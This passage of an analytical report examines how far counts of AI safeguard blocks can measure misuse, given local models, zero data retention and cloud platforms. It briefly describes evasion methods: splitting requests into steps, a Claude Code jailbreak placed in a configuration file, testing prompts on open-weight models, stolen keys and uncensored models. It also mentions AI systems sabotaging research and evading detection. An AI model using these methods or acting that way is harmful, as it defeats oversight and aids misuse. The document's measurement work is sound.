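Google can do this because the phone sends a message, which a copy of gpt-oss-120b on a computer with no internet connection doesn't do. Clio needs the transcript on Anthropic's servers, Private Cloud Compute is itself a server, and Recorder uploads its encrypted transcripts before they can be counted. Secure aggregation requires every participant to submit a masked figure. These methods protect information after it leaves the user's machine, so they can't be applied to information that stays there.

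The makers of programs such as Ollama or LM Studio could add an optional counter that reports refusals through secure aggregation, which would show them only the total across all users. This might give a fair picture of ordinary local use if enough people switched it on. Someone with a reason to hide could leave it off, and a model altered to stop refusing would produce no refusals to count.

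## How far the gaps undermine an industry-wide count

An optional counter in Ollama would capture some of the missing demands but not others. How much any remedy can recover depends on what is missing: the safeguard, a record of the event, the text needed to check that record, or access to the record.

| Case | What is missing | What someone could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Altered open-weight model on a private machine | The safeguard | Count the altered models on offer, but not their use |
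| Intact open-weight model on a private machine | Access to any record, and often the record itself | Ask organisations to log and report; individuals can decline |
| Harmful task split into innocent-looking requests | The event, because no safeguard reacts | Search stored text for patterns before it expires |
| Trained refusal under zero data retention (ZDR) | The event record | Label refusals before deletion, from now on |
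| Classifier block under ZDR | The content | Count the block without rechecking it |
| Block on a cloud platform | The developer's access to the record | Ask the platform for totals |

The gap on cloud platforms is the easiest to fill. A regulator could ask AWS and Microsoft for monthly totals and set a rule for counting blocks that two companies both recorded. Missing event records are harder to fix, because nobody can create them afterwards. A provider that starts labelling refusals for its zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers in January will still have no figure for the previous December. When someone runs an altered model on a home computer, there is no demand on a safeguard to recover.

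Zero data retention undermines an industry-wide count less than local use does, because a provider can count a blocked request without keeping the prompt. It has nonetheless caused the loudest arguments between developers and customers.

### How much of the total a count captures

Suppose that AI services log a share c of all sessions, and that demands are k times as frequent in the unlogged sessions as in the logged ones. For every c demands in the logs there are (1 − c)k outside them, so the logs contain this share of all demands:

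c / (c + (1 − c)k)

In an invented example, the industry logs 800 million sessions in a month and finds 10 demands per million, or 8,000 in total. Another 200 million sessions go unrecorded, so c is 0.8. If demands are equally frequent in both groups (k = 1), the unrecorded sessions add 2,000 and the true total is 10,000. If demands are 20 times as frequent in the unrecorded sessions, those sessions add 40,000 and the true total is 48,000, so the count captures only 17% of demands even though it covers 80% of sessions.

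The table gives the share of demands captured for other values.

| Sessions logged | k = 0.1 | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 50% | 17% | 5% |
| 80% | 98% | 80% | 44% | 17% |
| 95% | 99% | 95% | 79% | 49% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 83% |

The count captures half of all demands when k equals c/(1 − c), which is 4 if 80% of sessions are logged and 19 if 95% are.

There appears to be no published figure for k, and using one value for all unlogged use would hide large differences. Suppose half of the 200 million unrecorded sessions come from businesses with half the logged demand rate, and the rest come from local models with 20 times the logged rate. The businesses would add 500 demands to the 8,000 logged, and the local models would add 20,000, for a total of 28,500. If all the businesses agreed to report, coverage of sessions would rise from 80% to 90%, but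 the count would rise only from 8,000 to 8,500. The users who are easiest to recruit probably have the fewest demands to report.

The value of c is uncertain too, because nobody knows how much use is local. An analyst can calculate coverage for the services that report, or for all hosted use if every host cooperates, but not for the whole industry.

### When demands move to unlogged services

Suppose that half of the 8,000 logged demands move to services that keep no records. The count falls to 4,000, while the total number of demands stays at 48,000. Dividing by the number of sessions doesn't reveal the change, because the people who left accounted for perhaps a few thousand sessions out of 800 million. The published rate therefore also halves, from 10 per million to 5. A minister who saw either figure could easily conclude that the problem had halved.

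There is some evidence that refused users carry on elsewhere. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a covert influence operation against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user also had it edit status reports suggesting that the operation had gone ahead without OpenAI's model. OpenAI could count the refusal, but it might never have learned what happened next if the user hadn't brought those reports to ChatGPT.

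The same user's reports described a wider effort with at least hundreds of staff and locally deployed AI models, especially Chinese ones. The reports don't establish that a local model did the planning that ChatGPT refused to do, since the staff may have done it themselves.

Other groups use several models at once, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that their number is growing. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) gives the example of Chinese-language accounts that used ChatGPT to research phishing automation they wanted to run on DeepSeek, a Chinese model. OpenAI also confirmed that it had disrupted a group Anthropic had recently reported. If the two companies added up the groups they had banned, they would count that group twice. Adding up blocked requests would avoid this error, because each company blocks different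 requests.

### Why many criminals stay with commercial models

Criminals' own complaints are some of the best evidence against a mass departure from commercial models. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found forum users of all skill levels exploring self-hosted open models to avoid moderation and account bans. They put the cost at $5,000 to $50,000, depending on the performance they wanted, and admitted that the models often make things up. One seller of hacking tools called local deployment "more of a burden than something productive". Many users stayed with commercial models and shared tips on which providers were less strict.

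Tests from RAPTOR, an open-source framework for security research, support the complaints. Commercial models consistently wrote exploit code that compiled, at about $0.03 per vulnerability, while the framework's documentation rated models run through Ollama as "often broken". But Check Point Research warns that the most capable attackers leave far fewer traces in open forums, so its evidence is least likely to include the people most able to run a good local model.

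Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report*, which covers January to June 2026, describes a "profound operational shift" in which criminals have gained easy access to open-source AI. Flashpoint, which sells threat intelligence, collected over 22 million posts about AI and crime. But posts are a poor guide to how much criminals use AI, and those with access to a model don't necessarily rely on it.

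Some users who appear to have left the large AI providers are still using them. Transmit Security, another security vendor, relays a finding by Google that underground products advertised as private malicious models were sometimes wrappers around commercial AI services. A buyer may think he has stopped using the large providers while one of them still processes, and perhaps logs, his requests. Transmit Security also cites CrowdStrike's finding that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model, though that may partly reflect ChatGPT's fame.

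ReliaQuest, another security company, reports that forum users weigh capability and reliability against cost and control. The balance may shift, because open models have been catching up with closed ones, as the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) noted. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, reports that open models already speed up expert attackers' work but can't run a whole campaign on request. It also describes a hacker who used two commercial models, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies.

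The evidence suggests that commercial models still received much of the criminal use in early 2026, but k could still be large. If local models handled 5% of sessions and 20% of harmful requests (both figures invented), k would be 4.75. The count could still capture 80% of the harmful requests, because so few sessions were local. The share of demands outside the logs therefore matters more than k alone, and it can't be estimated from forum posts.

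### Leaving the count without leaving the service

A person can also go uncounted while still using a provider's model. Forum users advise one another to split requests into steps, asking for an explanation before asking for code. Check Point Research also found a packaged jailbreak for Claude Code that puts its instructions in a configuration file, which the tool reads when it starts. If either method works, the safeguard doesn't act, so the log has no block to count.

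Attackers may also be able to test prompts elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues warn in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that open-weight models may help attackers find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Someone could try 300 versions of a prompt on a downloaded model and take only the successful one to ChatGPT. If it also worked there, OpenAI would record no blocks, whereas it might have recorded 299 if the person had tried every version on ChatGPT. However, a prompt that defeats one model may fail on another.

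Stolen access keys cause a different error. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a hacktivist campaign that ran for a month entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the requests appeared to come from those customers. Anthropic's total would still include blocks on such requests, but a breakdown by industry or country would assign them to the victims. If a victim had ZDR, it would presumably cover the thief's requests too.

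### Whether use without safeguards belongs in the count

Someone who moves to an altered model may make the same harmful request as before, but no safeguard acts on it. One view is that such requests fall outside a demand count, because the count measures demands on safeguards. This keeps the definition clear. A provider can use the figure to see how often its filters have to act and how many people it needs to review flags, and nobody has to guess what happens on private machines.

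The weakness of this view is that the count can fall while people make as many harmful requests as before. If the 4,000 demands in the earlier example move to altered models, the total number of demands really does fall, from 48,000 to 44,000. A company that hosts models could also improve the industry's figures by switching off its filter. If the filter had been blocking 1,000 requests a month, the monthly count would fall by 1,000, and under this definition the fall would be accurate.

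The narrow definition is less of a problem for chemical plants than for AI models on home computers, which nobody inspects. Safety codes require relief valves on pressure vessels, and an inspector can see when one is missing.

The opposing view is that a public indicator misleads if it leaves out use without safeguards, because the public mainly wants to know about misuse. The amount left out could be substantial. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study by 10a Labs, found 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had removed the safeguards. Others had repackaged each one an average of 2.4 times. Unlike Casper's keyword search, the study separates originals from copies. It also identified 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used uncensored models. It classified 25% of them, about 410, as explicitly malicious, and the harmful requests from these applications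 might never reach a safeguard.

These figures support the objection but, like Casper's, they don't show how many requests people make. The study also did not classify the other 75% as explicitly malicious, so an analyst couldn't count every session with an uncensored model as misuse.

Even if someone counted harmful requests to altered models, those requests wouldn't be comparable to demands. Someone ChatGPT refuses six times makes six demands, while an altered model may answer the first request. Adding the two counts would give the ChatGPT user's goal six times the weight of the other user's because of the safeguard, and the weights would change whenever a provider made its filter stricter.

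The narrow definition is therefore better for the count, but the objection is right about how people will read it. A publisher could label the figure "blocks at reporting services" rather than "attempted misuse", and print figures on unguarded models beside it without adding the two together. Some of the figures on unguarded models would be fairly easy to keep up to date. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* reports that three accounts produced 52% of the 8,164 compressed copies on Hugging Face, so an analyst could track much of the supply of ready-to-run copies by watching those accounts, at least until they stopped or changed names.

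### Confidential reports to a government

A government could collect each company's figures in confidence and publish only the total. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, recommend this kind of confidential reporting, potentially as industry-wide aggregates, for data on how AI companies use AI in their own research. One of their proposed measures resembles a demand count, because it would record every attempt by an AI system to subvert a company's research, such as by sabotaging an experiment, whether or not the attempt succeeded.

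Chan and colleagues rate that measure's sensitivity as moderate to high, because news of such attempts could damage confidence in a company's products. A developer might have the same concern about publishing the requests for help with biological weapons that it has blocked. Chan and colleagues also warn that the number of recorded incidents could be far below the true number, since an AI system may try to avoid detection. People who misuse chatbots also try to avoid detection.

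Unlike secure aggregation, confidential reporting would give the government each company's own figure, so it could look for the mistakes that a combined total hides. The companies would have to trust the government to keep the figures secret, including from lawyers suing them.

Voluntary schemes may not attract enough companies. Wei and Heim say the confidential scheme for US aviation has received over two million reports since 1975. A railway scheme modelled on it, also run by NASA, signed up only 23 of about 800 companies, and some left because they thought it was ineffective. AI use is probably more concentrated than the railway industry, so a dozen developers and cloud platforms could cover most hosted traffic. But they compete fiercely, which Wei and Heim think may discourage them from sharing information.

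Even a voluntary reporting scheme as successful as aviation's would be of limited help in producing an industry-wide count. Investigators can learn a lot from its two million reports about how things go wrong, but they can't calculate a rate from them, because nobody knows how many events went unreported.

A legal duty to report would bring more companies into the count if it was tightly defined. Some US states exempted breaches of encrypted data from their notification laws, and companies then did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the key. States that closed this loophole saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches, according to research that Wei and Heim cite. A law on AI safeguards could create a similar loophole if it exempted customers with zero data retention (ZDR). A provider could move its riskiest customers to ZDR and report fewer demands, although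 it could still count how often its safeguards blocked those customers.

### Following a fixed panel of services

A fixed panel would measure changes in demands without trying to estimate the industry's total. Statisticians measure inflation in a similar way, by following the prices of a fixed basket of goods. A panel for AI might consist of five developers' interfaces, three cloud platforms, two companies that host open models and thirty hospitals that run their own. Each would report its blocks and exposure every month, and all would use the same definition.

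A panel of this kind could reveal some movement between services. If blocks fell at the strict commercial providers in the same month that they rose at the companies hosting open models, people probably moved from one to the other. A single industry-wide total would hide this. The panel would still miss anyone who switched to running a model on their own computer at home.

Changes to classifiers would be a bigger practical problem than changes in membership, because developers often update their classifiers. The panel could deal with this by having each member run its old and new classifiers on the same traffic for a month. Suppose that in June the old classifier flags 1,000 requests and the new one flags 1,300. In July, with similar exposure, the new classifier flags 1,430. The real increase is 10%, from 1,300 to 1,430, but comparing July's figure with the old classifier's 1,000 would show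 a rise of 43%.

Members with ZDR customers would have to run both classifiers on live traffic, because they couldn't rerun June's prompts in July. The comparison also wouldn't correct for changes in users' behavior after they discover the new filter.

A panel becomes less representative over time. A service that was popular when the panel began may lose its users, and new products may attract misuse that no member sees. If the list of members is public, people planning something harmful can avoid those members' services, but keeping the list secret would make the figures harder to trust.

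### Publishing a statement of coverage

Whoever publishes a count could state exactly what it covers. An invented statement for the 8,000 demands might read as follows:

- The figure covers nine developers and three cloud platforms, with 800 million sessions between them.
- It includes blocks by classifiers and leaves out refusals that come from a model's training.
- Reviewers checked 500 blocks from customers whose text was available and judged 60% of them genuine.
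- It leaves out local use, which nobody has measured.

Readers could use the statement to judge whether two months' figures are comparable. If next month's figure covered ten developers, they would know that part of any rise came from the newly added developer.

The publisher could also test how much the result depends on the missing data. If there were 200 million unrecorded sessions, with a demand rate between half and 20 times the logged rate, the total would be between 9,000 and 48,000 demands. That range is only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate it. Since nobody knows the volume of local use, the publisher can't honestly give an upper limit for the whole industry.

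Anthropic has published part of such a statement for a different kind of count. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. They say these were only some of the accounts banned in that period, chosen because there was enough detail to classify the activity. They don't give the total number of bans, so a reader can't calculate what share the 832 represent.

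### Testing the safeguards directly

A developer can learn how well its safeguards work without counting anyone's requests. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, describe how a hypothetical developer could do this:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the danger, such as steps toward a biological weapon.
2. A red team, hired to attack the system, tries to get useful answers to them.
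3. The developer records how many requests each member fulfils and how long it takes.
4. It adds time for obstacles tested separately, such as having to open a new account after a ban.
5. It combines the results with expert estimates of how much time a novice would be willing to spend, to calculate how much risk remains.

The testing continues after release because attackers share new methods. If the estimated risk approaches a set limit, the developer strengthens the safeguards or restricts access.

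None of this requires a customer's prompts, so ZDR and privacy law don't interfere with it. The result also doesn't depend on c or k. A red team can find a safeguard's weaknesses even if every real attacker has moved to a private machine.

For the same reason, a test can't show how often people attempt misuse. Clymer and colleagues rely on experts to judge how willing people are to spend time on an attack, and those judgements could be wrong. They designed the method for assistants that a developer controls, and it doesn't cover arguments about open-weight models. Testing an altered model would confirm that it has no working safeguards, but its maker probably already advertises that.

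Red-team tests and counts of blocked requests are more useful together. Suppose the number of requests a developer blocks falls by half in six months. If a red team that used to need 10 hours to get past the safeguards now needs 40, attackers may have given up or gone elsewhere. If it now needs only two, more attacks are probably succeeding without triggering the filter. These hours are invented, but an industry body could measure real ones using a common set of requests and publish them beside the counts.

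### What a count can still tell people

A count gives a lower bound on demands if someone first removes false alarms and duplicates. In the invented coverage statement, reviewers judged 60% of a sample of 500 blocks genuine. With a random sample of that size, the true share could easily be four percentage points lower, so a cautious publisher might say that at least 4,400 of the 8,000 blocks were genuine. That claim would hold whatever happened on private machines. It would be less certain for ZDR customers, whose blocks the reviewers couldn't check, and the publisher would still need to subtract any blocks that two companies both reported.

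A lower bound can show that a kind of misuse exists and is common enough to deserve attention, but it can't show that misuse is rare or be used to rank developers. If the lower bound for blocked biological weapons requests were three, the true number could still be three thousand.

One developer can also follow its own trend if its coverage, definitions and detection stay the same. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. The way they chose the accounts could also have affected the increase, if investigators wrote more detailed summaries of serious cases later in the year.

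The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds, in its commentary *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*, that Anthropic can see misuse only of its own models, and that sophisticated attackers may deliberately go elsewhere. This seriously limits what the 832 accounts show about the industry, but it doesn't explain the rise in the share of high-risk accounts. If the most dangerous attackers had been leaving Claude, that share would normally have fallen.

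Counts of blocked requests also fall when people move to unlogged services, so an analyst who sees a fall has to rule out migration as well as weaker detection. The main alternative explanations for a rise are better detection, false alarms, and users arriving from other services. The developer can investigate the first two with its own data.

Sudden changes are easier to interpret than slow ones. If a provider usually blocks 40 requests a day for one kind of malware and one day blocks 900, with the same classifier and similar traffic, something has caused the jump. It may be an attack, a security company's test or a new jailbreak that people are sharing. The provider can start investigating that day without knowing the industry's total.
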